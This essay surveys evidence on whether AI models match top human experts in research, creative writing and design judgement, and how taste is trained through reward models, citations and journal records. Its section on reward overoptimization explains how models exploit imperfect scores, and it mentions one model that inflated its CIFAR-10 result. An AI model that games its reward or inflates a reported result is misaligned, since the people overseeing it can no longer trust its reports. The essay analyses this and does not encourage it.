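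These figures also help test whether agents mainly lack persistence. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every hour, doubling the length of a task would square its success rate. The 46% on the shorter tasks would become about 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI measured 35%. Agents therefore seem to cope better with long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, unless researchers give them only the easier long ones. The type of task makes a larger difference than its length, as shown by the following rates from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

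| Task at OpenAI | Estimated share that agents complete without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Quick feedback alone doesn't explain the order. Agents did worst on the code that runs a finished model, even though programmers can test it for speed and errors. The work may depend on a large private codebase, or the tests may miss much of what makes such code good, so a low success rate doesn't by itself show poor taste.

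The researchers' own accounts are more informative about judgement. They told OpenAI that agents were weak at planning experiments and produced unreliable results, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of correcting. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* cites an earlier OpenAI report covering the months to July, when more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that agents also did little high-level planning. They may be bad at it, or researchers may prefer to do it themselves.

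The agents are still helpful. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team to keep the agents for three months. A researcher who already knows which ideas to test may gain a great deal from an assistant with poor taste, because it can test more of them.

OpenAI also asked researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, pretraining researchers credited people with all the ideas they named and said AI had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. According to Infobae, one said Codex had supplied key insights. Another had thought of the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with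 every idea they named for both models.

This evidence comes from interviews, and people may remember their own contributions better than a program's. Someone who asks an agent for 20 suggestions and develops the best one may feel, with some reason, that the idea was theirs, since recognising it was part of the work. The evidence for a change between the two models also comes from only a few researchers in one team. It suggests that agents are starting to contribute ideas in a field where good ideas are worth a lot of money, but people still decided which to pursue.

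The largest choices in research may be harder for agents than anything OpenAI counted. In a conversation with Patel that 张 describes in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that poor judgement still limits models in research and engineering. He has repeatedly seen a new model impress people at first, then seem slow-witted after longer use. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, distinguishes research with a measurable target from science in which nobody can specify the target in advance. DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games when Alec Radford of OpenAI chose to train a model to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Trying to raise the scores that researchers were then working on would not have led him to that choice. But most people at the time didn't make it either, so few experts meet that standard.

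OpenAI's staff think they are still better than agents at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher believed staff were still better at choosing ideas but had no confidence that the advantage would last, as The Rundown AI also reports.

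## Are the best writers and designers still ahead?

Comparing writers and designers with AI requires either people's opinions or a formula for creativity. One such formula gives the clearest case of models overtaking the average person but not the best people.

### A test of unrelated words

In the *Divergent Association Task*, the test-taker names ten words that are as different from one another as possible. "Cat" and "parliament" would score higher together than "cat" and "dog". A program gives each word a position based on which words appear near it in ordinary text, and the score is the average distance between pairs of words, multiplied by 100. The test is meant to measure *divergent thinking*, the ability to produce many varied ideas, and people who do well on it also tend to think of more original uses for everyday objects.

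*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025, collecting 500 answers from each model. Several models beat the average person, but none reached the average score of the top half of people, and the top quarter and top tenth were even further ahead. GPT-4, a model from 2023, did best when its word choices were most random, with an average of 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores.

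If scores follow a bell curve, the top half of people average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so a model could beat 78% of people and still score below that average. The comparison also favours the people, because Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues chose the top groups by their scores on the same test. Some of those people scored higher than they usually would, whereas each model's score was an average of its good and bad attempts. If the correlation between people's scores on two attempts were 0.7, the top half would average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean the second time, roughly level with GPT-4. The top tenth would still average about 1.2, so the way they were chosen is much less likely to explain their lead.

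A model's rank also depends on its settings. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 beat 96% of people when it always chose the most likely next word.

It is less clear that the test measures creativity in a machine. For *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues wrote a simple program that picks words by the distances between them. It scored 94.1, against averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models, though nobody would call it creative. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) objects that the test captures only novelty, while a creative idea must also be useful. Even in people, the link to real creative work is weak. Scores on the word test correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on the everyday-objects test, which correlate at only about 0.2 with people's own reports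 of what they have achieved. Still, of the tests that Schapiro and colleagues tried on models, this one best predicted the models' performance on creative writing benchmarks.

Newer models have taken the word test, but their scores haven't been compared with those of the best people. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave it to 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased. The human benchmark was the average score of 26,585 people, with no separate figure for the top scorers.

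*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat, though it uses different tasks. In it, 201 people and 80 models suggested unusual uses for objects, proposed scientific ideas, solved design problems, completed metaphors and wrote short stories. A program scored the answers for novelty and variety. On a scale where zero is about average, the best person scored 0.65 and the best model, Kimi K2 from September 2025, scored 0.53. Asked what to do with a brick, both joked about phones. The person suggested using it to show parents why their old HTC wouldn't activate, and the model suggested selling it as a "dumb-phone" for digital detox holidays.

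This is weak evidence of a human lead. People made up 72% of the entrants, so if people and models were equally good, a person would have come first 72% of the time. People also made up about the same share of the top 30 as of the whole field. The scoring is questionable, because Ministral 8B, a small model, came third among the models on these five tasks but 69th on the much wider set of creativity benchmarks that Beaty and colleagues also ran. And the 201 people weren't chosen for their talent, so the best of them may be much less skilled than the best writers or inventors alive.

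Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed research up to June 2026 and concluded that models beat the average person in most comparisons of divergent thinking, while top human performers stay ahead in large samples. This summary is fair, but most of the studies measure how unusual an answer is, and a good editor would also consider whether anyone wants to read it.

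### Trained writers against models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, put that question to readers. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, and asked them to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and George Saunders. For each author, a writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage, then wrote up to 450 words with the same content. The writers chose whom to imitate, had no time limit and earned $75 a passage.

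Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions. For a second round, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and *fine-tuned* a separate copy of GPT-4o on each, which means they trained the existing model further on a narrow set of examples. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained each copy to turn the summaries back into its author's prose. They left out the passages the writers had to recreate.

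The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then judged pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The judges chose the better-written passage and, when shown the original, the one closer to the author's style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which can make a preference look stronger than it is. They divide the odds of a reader choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage 74% of the time, they favour it by less than three to one, but the two odds are about 2.85 and 0.35, so the ratio is about 8. The table gives each odds ratio with the share of choices that went to the AI.

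| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 (about 27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 (about 29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (about 57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (about 51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The trained writers clearly rejected the prompted models' work but moderately preferred the fine-tuned model's. Their 58% preference for it on quality has a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 63%, so the reversal is probably real, but the model's lead could be very small. General readers thought even the prompted models wrote better than the trained writers.

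*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports more extreme figures from the same experiment. Experts chose the human passage 82.7% of the time in the first round and the AI passage 62.2% of the time in the second. These figures use the majority verdict of three experts on each pair, which makes any preference look stronger. If three people each independently choose the AI passage 58% of the time, their majority will choose it about 62% of the time.

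Readers' reasons help explain why the groups differed. General readers praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. The 28 trained writers wrote more about the narrator's voice, the rhythm and particular images, and often picked out the same phrase. They also agreed with one another about which passage was better far more than general readers did, so their verdicts reflected more than individual preference.

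### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning gave GPT-4o no experience of love or grief, so a writer doesn't need such experience to produce a short passage that trained readers prefer. This counts against the strong version of the view that taste depends on being human. The model was already capable of writing well, but its ordinary training had left it with habits that experts disliked.

Clichés were one of those habits. A commercial detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the first round, the higher the detector rated the likelihood that AI had written a passage, the less likely trained writers were to choose it. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of that effect before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards.

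The fine-tuned models had still learned from people, since each author had chosen every sentence in the collected works used for training. The result, which cost a median of only $81 per author to produce, supports Shankar's claim that models can absorb an expert's taste. It doesn't show that a model could develop a voice as distinctive as Han Kang's without her books.

The experiment also left out most of what a novelist has to decide. The summaries supplied the events, the point of view and often the images. In a passage based on Marilynne Robinson, both the writer and the model had to include berries, a missing woman called Sylvie, Lot's wife and a statue. Nobody had to decide that these belonged together, keep a reader interested for 300 pages or notice late in a book that an early chapter was a mistake. Judging short passages side by side may also favour smooth prose. After learning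 the results, one writer worried that they had looked mainly for readability and picked the easier passage over the more unusual one.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon also explain that they didn't compare the AI with the real authors because readers might have recognised the originals or found them online. The AI therefore beat people imitating Robinson, not Robinson herself. The imitators were talented, and several have since won major fellowships or book contracts, but they were mostly students aged 25 to 35 writing in someone else's voice. The AI had also trained on the author's complete works, while the imitators' instructions contained only 20 passages. A better test of the top few per cent would compare new, unpublished pages by established authors, written in their own style, with the work of models trained on their earlier books.

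All the models in the experiment are now old. In the same test, a 2026 model might win over trained readers with prompting alone, or it might still show the old habits. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones, but those readers were closer to the general public than to the 28 writers.

### When every model has the same idea

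A passage can win a blind comparison and still closely resemble many others. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from a collection of 26,000 that people had made to a chatbot, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They scored the similarity of the answers on a scale where unrelated texts get 0.1 to 0.2 and identical texts get 1. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

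These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that Jiang and colleagues never collected human answers. Two descriptions of a phone case will share a subject, a length and much of their vocabulary even if the ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs of the answers that Jiang and colleagues collected did so two or three times as often, so some similarity remains after allowing for this overlap.

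In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and reported two main groups of answers, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found one dominant idea and many rare ones, with rivers in 80.5% of the 750 answers and weavers in 13.6%. Of the 12 subjects they tried, time drew some of the least varied answers. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied, so models can produce other ideas when pushed.

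Unlike the metaphors, the word test includes a human comparison. The most common word in people's lists was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of them. GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, and GPT-5.4, the highest scorer that Schapiro and colleagues tested, used "quasar" in 39 out of 40. These figures compare one model's repeated answers with the answers of many different people, and one person who took the test 40 times with no memory of earlier attempts might repeat words too. This is still the comparison that matters to readers, because millions of people use the same few models.

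This sameness does little harm in ordinary work. A shop loses almost nothing if its description of a phone case is similar to another shop's. But a poetry editor who might accept the first good poem about the river of time would have little use for the next nine, however well written. The best writers are valuable partly because nobody else would have written what they did, so a model that finds the same good idea every time will be most useful for mid-level work and least useful at the top of a field.

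Sameness could also limit the quality of a model's best work. A model could win most blind comparisons while people still wrote nearly all the outstanding work. Suppose the quality of people's stories follows a bell curve, and a model's stories are half a standard deviation better on average but vary only half as much. The model's story would be better than the average human story 84% of the time. But about one human story in 160 would be at least 2.5 standard deviations above the human average, compared with about one in 30,000 of the model's. These figures are invented, and stories with similar ideas can still differ in quality.

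AI judges may also have trouble recognising such work. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set and found that models' ratings matched people's less well when the people disagreed with one another. Original writing often divides its readers, as *Ulysses* divided Woolf and Nabokov. A model that learns from average preferences could therefore judge solid work well but be poor at judging work that later changes people's taste.

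Chakrabarty and colleagues used fine-tuning to get 30 distinct styles out of one model, which suggests that the sameness of AI writing isn't permanent. But each of those styles was already the style of an existing writer.

### Visual design

Public claims about AI and visual design often come from people with something to sell. Ben Blumenrose, a designer who runs a venture capital firm that invests in a maker of website-building tools, said in Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* that AI-made websites were five times better than a year earlier. He could still recognise them by their floating dashboards and endless colour gradients, though this does not show that they are worse. He expected recognising them to become very hard within six months to a year.

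Figma, which makes design software, told Fast Company that off-the-shelf models often can't judge design quality reliably. Figma trains its own models on examples that its designers have picked as good or great, so it has a commercial reason to find off-the-shelf ones lacking.

Independent evidence from marketing supports this. Beaty and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Ninad Bhat and colleagues, in which AI judges agreed poorly with human experts about which marketing ideas were more creative. That result may not hold for page layouts, and the models are more than a year old. Epoch's overcrowded chart is a more recent failure, but it is a single example. To measure experts' advantage in design, researchers could show working designers and models the same pairs of layouts, as Baig and colleagues did with research proposals. Before comparing the two groups, they could check how often the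 designers agree with each other.

### Whose taste sets the standard

Andrew Maynard, an academic with nearly 40 years' experience, had Claude Fable 5 write a paper that extended his own research. In Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish*, he says the ideas impressed him but the prose was hard to read, as though the model had studied academic papers without knowing what it is like to read one. He spent three days editing the paper line by line, keeping most of the substance but changing the presentation. Then he removed the names and asked Fable 5, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok which version was better. All four chose Fable 5's draft.

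Fable 5 explained that its version was more concise, spent less time on introductory metaphors, didn't labour its arguments, and ended each paragraph with a "mic drop" moment. Maynard considers all of these faults. A reader who isn't an expert may need an argument explained more than once, and a dramatic last line in every paragraph soon becomes tiresome. But he wonders whether his idea of good writing is out of date.

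This is one paper, and Maynard admits that his version wasn't his best work. Agreement among four models is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent readers, since models have similar tastes. Maynard's opposite verdict doesn't settle the matter either, because he was judging his own editing. Readers in his field who didn't know which version was whose would be better judges, especially if someone tested what they had understood.

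Beaty and colleagues report a larger comparison in which the result depended on the judge. People had rated 300 human stories and 120 by GPT-4 almost equally for creativity, with averages of 2.93 and 2.94 out of 5. A GPT model gave the same human stories an average of 3.09 and GPT-4's stories 3.92. Beaty and colleagues also built their own judge, which still rated GPT-4's stories higher, but by a smaller margin.

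Self-preference may have more to do with ideas than with style. Beaty and colleagues had a model rewrite 50 answers from their creative tasks, making people's answers more polished and models' answers more casual, and their judge's scores barely changed. Maynard's experience seems to conflict with this, because he mostly changed the presentation. But he reworked a whole paper over three days, while their test used quick rewrites of short answers.

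Maynard has met a growing number of people who believe a paper is good because it got good reviews from AI. If authors start revising their work until it gets such reviews, expert writing will become more like the models' writing, and the measured gap between experts and models could close without the models getting any better.

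## Can taste be trained?

A biased AI judge does more damage when developers train other models on its verdicts, because those models learn to produce whatever it rates highly. But training taste usually requires an automatic judge. An editor might compare a hundred pairs of openings in a day, while a training run may need hundreds of thousands of verdicts. Reward models supply the rest by learning from a limited number of human choices and predicting the others.

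### From a choice to a training signal

Suppose an editor compares two openings and picks A. The reward model reads both and gives them scores, a and b. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the scores into the probability that someone will prefer A:

P(A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here e is about 2.718. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

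Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices. Each correction is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected option. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the model gives A a 73% chance of being picked and B a 27% chance, so the scores move nearly three times as far when the editor picks B as when she picks A. The corrections balance out when people pick A 73% of the time. Each correction also changes the scores of similar openings, so the reward model can score work that nobody has compared.

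The developer then has the main model write, say, 16 openings, and training makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. Most methods also penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, since it might otherwise drift into strange text that happens to score well.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score wouldn't change its predictions. A reward model trained on such choices can't learn that both openings are bad.

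### How averaging can lose the best rater

In a hypothetical example, Ana, Ben and Carla compare pairs of openings, one plain and one strange, and the strange one is usually better. Ana, the best editor of the three, picks the strange one 90% of the time, while Ben and Carla each pick it 20% of the time. If all three judge equally many pairs, the strange openings win 43% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores them about 0.27 points below the plain ones. Ana's choices alone would have put them 2.2 points above.

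More data from the same three people would only make the 43% estimate more precise, and training would still make strange openings rarer. Counting Ana's choices twice would raise the figure to 55%, and training would then make strange openings more common. But to know that Ana is the one to trust, the developer needs a record of how her choices turned out.

Averaging ratings helps when raters want the same thing and make random mistakes, but it also removes real differences between them. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) tries to improve on a baseline model trained by reinforcement learning to discover users' preferences by asking questions. The baseline failed at this task. An engineer wanted technical depth and an artist wanted analogies, but the model asked them, and six other users with different preferences, the same three questions in the same order.

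### Citations as feedback

Because expert raters are scarce, some researchers use records produced by a whole field. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, first posted in March 2026, Jingqi Tong and colleagues used citations to build 720,341 pairs of papers from a pool of 2.1 million. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and about the same date, but one had clearly more citations. The team then trained models called Scientific Judge to read both titles and abstracts, reason in writing, and pick the more cited paper. A correct pick earned a reward of 1, and a wrong pick earned 0.

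Training raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs of papers. The model got credit for a pair only if it picked the right paper whichever one came first, so guessing would score about 25%. On papers from 2025, published after the training data ended, its score rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. Older models also improved on these papers, including some released before any of the papers came out, so memory can't explain the gains.

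Some of the skill carried over to other fields. A copy of the model trained only on computer science improved from 64% to 71% in physics and from 80% to 83% in mathematics. These gains were between a third and two fifths of those from training on all the fields in the dataset. The fully trained model also improved from 65% to 71% on 160 pairs of biology papers, although the dataset included no biology.

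But GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without any special training, too close to the trained model's 82.7% to call a difference. The training brought a small model up to the level of a leading one. This supports the view that general progress will bring taste with it, at least if predicting citations counts as taste.

### Fashion and fame

One objection to learning taste from citations is that scientists tend to cite famous colleagues and fashionable topics. In one example, Scientific Judge correctly picked a paper on a new training algorithm over one on generating practice data, on the grounds that such algorithms stay useful for longer. But the winning paper also came from the team behind the Qwen models, which are popular with researchers, so it would probably have attracted attention anyway.

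Tong and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the improvement came from favoring well-known professors or popular subjects. The judge never sees the authors' names, though it might guess them. In one set of 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. In another set of 245 pairs, the papers' titles and abstracts had similar content. Training still raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on both sets, so neither explanation can account for all of the improvement.

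Even with these controls, citation counts can still reflect much besides quality. Two papers by one professor may have different co-authors, and only one may have had a publicity campaign. Two papers on the same subject can count as similar even if only one uses that year's popular method. A paper that gets a few citations early is also easier to find, so it collects more, whatever its quality.

The test on later papers can't separate fashion from lasting value either. It used citation counts from July 2026, when the 2025 papers were about seven to nineteen months old, and a fashion can easily last that long.

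Better evidence comes from peer review. The citation-trained judge improved from 77% to 88.5% at telling which of two papers had received higher marks from the ICLR conference's reviewers, who gave their marks before the citations built up. However, each pair matched one of the year's highest-rated papers with one of its lowest-rated, typically about six points apart on a ten-point scale. The main citation test also left out close calls, because one paper in each pair had to have at least twice as many citations as the other. No scientists judged the same pairs, so we don't know whether a specialist would score above or below the judge's 83%.

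### Training a model to have better ideas

The team also used a small version of the judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that reads about a recent paper and proposes a follow-up. In training, it writes eight ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. After training on 4,000 papers, the model's ideas beat those of the untrained model 81.5% of the time. On papers published after the training period, they won 83% of the time.

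Three other language models picked the winners by predicting which idea would be cited more. A second Thinker, trained using a judge that had not learned from citations, won 73% of the time. So nearly three quarters of the first Thinker's improvement beyond 50% did not require citation data, and may have come from learning to write proposals that language models like. Nobody carried out the ideas, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation.

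### Learning from what journals accepted

A journal's decision to publish comes earlier than citations and depends less on later fashion. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou sorted journals in eight fields into four tiers of prestige. They used one model to reduce each article to a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out its results, authors and journal, then trained other models on thousands of these pitches to predict the journal's tier.

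The management test also included people. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members judged about eight pitches each, and 174 junior researchers judged about 15 each.

| Judge of management pitches | Correct tier (guessing gives 25%) |
|---|---|
| Eleven leading AI models, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
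| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Small Qwen3 model trained on journal records | 59.2% |

The majority vote leaves out the 31 of 120 pitches on which the experts tied. At first glance, a model that can run on one ordinary server chip seems to have better taste than the people who run the journals.

One reason for doubt is that the subject of a pitch can reveal its tier. In psychology, where the best model reached 85.5%, the second tier includes the *Journal of Environmental Psychology*, the third includes journals on ageing, happiness and women, and the bottom tier has journals on religion, infancy and ecology. A model could score well by learning which subjects belong to which tier, without assessing the quality of the ideas. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models score near chance, although they probably already contain information about which journals are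 prestigious. But an untrained model has no basis for predicting that this particular list ranks environmental psychology above research on happiness. Comparing good and weak pitches on the same subject would be a better test.

The four-way test also gives lower scores to judges who rank pitches well but put the boundaries between tiers in the wrong places. Six of the 11 leading models never used the bottom tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. Gong and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models lenient. When models only had to say which of two pitches came from the better journal, GPT-4.1 scored 84% with training and 76% without it, while GPT-5.2 scored 79%. The trained model's lead over GPT-5.2 was 5 percentage points on this test, compared with 24 on the four-way test.

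The editors probably had the same trouble. They agreed on the exact tier barely more often than chance, but agreed moderately about which pitches were better. They did no pairwise test, so their ability to rank pitches may be much closer to the trained model's than the table suggests. They also had only a paragraph to judge, whereas in their real work they have the whole paper.

A model trained to reason step by step before answering scored only 40.3%, well below one trained directly on examples. That fits Polanyi's claim that experts can't list what they rely on, though Scientific Judge does reason in writing and learned well. A model trained on journal decisions from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent papers, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer decisions. The model trained on older decisions placed papers in the top tier about 50% too often, apparently because standards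 had risen. A model's taste goes out of date, so an expert who keeps up with the field has an advantage until someone retrains it.

### One scientist's taste

Citations and journal tiers are averages over many people, so they have the same problem that Ana had. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the preferences of individual quantum computing researchers. Their system scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six qualities, including novelty and generality, and adds up the scores using a different set of weights for each researcher.

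Suppose proposal A scores 3 for novelty and 1 for generality, while B scores 1 and 3. A researcher who weights novelty at 0.75 and generality at 0.25 puts A one point ahead and has a 73% chance of choosing it. A colleague with the opposite weights puts B one point ahead. If their weights are averaged, the proposals tie. In the study, two researchers did make opposite choices on the same pairs.

The system uses hindsight while it learns to score proposals. A "teacher" model receives the research's outcome, including its results and citations, and identifies why a "student" model misjudged the original proposal. It might find that the student gave high marks for novelty whenever a proposal included a claim of novelty. The teacher can then rewrite the student's scoring instructions, but it can't pass on the outcome, and a separate check rejects instructions that reveal answers. When the student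 judges a new proposal, it receives only information that was available at the time.

Seven researchers each made 15 choices for the system to learn from and 10 to test it. A score of 1 would mean predicting every choice correctly whichever order the pair was shown in, and confident choices counted for more. The system scored 0.693, and the best competing method scored 0.642. But the system scored 0.680 before it had learned anything about the individual researchers, so personal adjustment gained the equivalent of about one pair out of 70.

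The shared part, which estimates what researchers in general prefer, has its own weakness. Quantum computing has few public reviews, so the estimates came from a panel of language models that had been told how the projects turned out. The proposals were also reconstructed from finished papers, which may have been in the underlying model's pretraining data. In a trial with 20 researchers from several fields, the personalised rankings won 68% of untied contests, measured by which proposals people opened, refined or adopted. This shows that the system can find work that interests a particular scientist, but the study didn't test whether the scientist's interests were good ones.

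### Familiar text wins

Even careful raters tend to prefer wording that feels familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this *typicality bias* in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that people had marked as equally correct. The answer to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful, and the effect was statistically significant.

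Training can greatly amplify a small bias. Suppose two openings are equally good, but the model was originally twice as likely to write the first. Raters prefer familiar text, so they score the first opening 0.35 points higher. If the penalty for changing the model's behaviour has a weight of 0.25, training multiplies the first opening's advantage by e^(0.35/0.25), or about four, making it about eight times as likely as the second. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more data doesn't help, since a reward model that fits the raters perfectly also copies their bias.

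The loss of variety also slows later training, because nearly identical openings get nearly identical scores. *PRISM* (2026) adds that rare but stronger answers become harder to find, and those are the ones a top editor would want.

Raters may not be the only cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among several options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same option. The paper attributes this to training models to follow instructions.

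To get more varied answers without retraining a model, Zhang and colleagues suggest asking it for several at once, along with their probabilities. In their tests, this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the method no better than simply asking for many answers at once. With the simple request, GPT-4o's first 50 answers to a set of easy questions covered 90% of the possibilities, against 69% with the original version of Zhang's method. Either way, someone still has to pick out the good answers. Fine-tuning can also restore variety, as it did when Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o on individual authors' books.

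### When a better score means worse work

A reward model approximates what the developer wants, and its scores become less reliable the more another model is optimized to raise them. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and random error, and the two vary equally. If a developer generates 1,000 openings and keeps the one with the highest score, half of its apparent lead over the average will be error.

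The results can be even worse when some bad answers score very well. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this using a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons it had labelled, then trained language models to score well with the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. More comparisons and bigger reward models delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small models learned almost nothing.

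That is a lot of comparisons to ask of a leading expert, and TASTE has only 92 pairs. Even when expert scores were used just as examples in a prompt, they improved some models and made others worse. Current models also exploit imperfect scores, as Fable 5 did when it inflated its CIFAR-10 result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to watch for a simultaneous drop in the variety of a model's answers, the variety of its phrases and the spread of its rewards.

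### Models that grade models

Replacing the human raters with a model is cheaper, but it introduces self-preference, a bias towards the model's own writing. The mechanism resembles typicality bias. A language model assigns higher probability to text like its own, and research from 2024 found that models gave likely text higher marks than people did, even when a different model had written it. In another experiment that year, GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those by people and other models about three quarters of the time, and models that were better at this favoured their own summaries more.

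The effect can be large. In Beaty and colleagues' comparison of stories, a GPT judge gave GPT-4 a lead of 0.83 points out of five that human readers didn't see. Even a small preference of this kind accumulates in training. Adding half a point to one text's score in the Bradley–Terry formula raises its chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to 62%, and the model then learns to write more of whatever earned the bonus.

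Scientific Thinker's results could have this problem. Its ideas were also compared with those of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and won 54% of the time on average, but the same three models were the judges. If each judge favoured its own ideas, Scientific Thinker did better than that figure suggests. A taste that all the models share would be harder to detect, because the comparison included no human ideas.

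### Have these methods matched the best experts?

Training can clearly teach a model to predict which of two options a community will prefer from short descriptions, at least when the options are far apart. It can also teach a model to imitate a writer's style well enough to please trained readers. Progress on learning the taste of individual scientists is much weaker. None of these methods was designed to teach a model to recognize when every option is poor or when to stop a project, and pairwise choices contain no information about either judgment.

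None of these models has been shown to match the top few per cent of human experts. Scientific Judge was not tested against people. The models trained on authors' books beat talented human imitators, but most of those were students. Gong and colleagues came closest to the right comparison by recruiting people who decide what leading journals publish, but they compared the model with the group's average and majority vote rather than with its best members.

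One of the 48 experts put every pitch in the correct tier. If each expert had a 36% chance of placing each of eight pitches correctly, the chance of at least one perfect score in the group would be only about 1.4%. That expert may have recognised some of the papers, been lucky, or have much better taste than colleagues whose votes counted equally. Testing the expert on another hundred pitches would have helped a lot in determining which, and if the score had held up, their choices might have made better training data than everyone else's.

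## How fast is the gap closing, and can volume make up for weaker judgement?

If a weaker judge could do as well by choosing from more ideas, a laboratory could manage without its best scientist's taste. A model can write a thousand research proposals overnight, while a person might write ten in a month. Whether the extra proposals make up for the model's weaker judgement depends on how much weaker it is, how similar the proposals are and what it costs to try one.

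### Choosing the best of many

Suppose the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, and a judge scores each one. The correlation between score and true quality, r, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses. If a proposal scores one standard deviation above the mean, its expected quality is only r standard deviations above the mean, because the rest of its score is error. In a batch of ten, the top score averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected quality of the judge's pick is 1.54 × r standard deviations above the mean. In a batch of 1,000, the top score averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the pick's expected quality rises to 3.24 × r.

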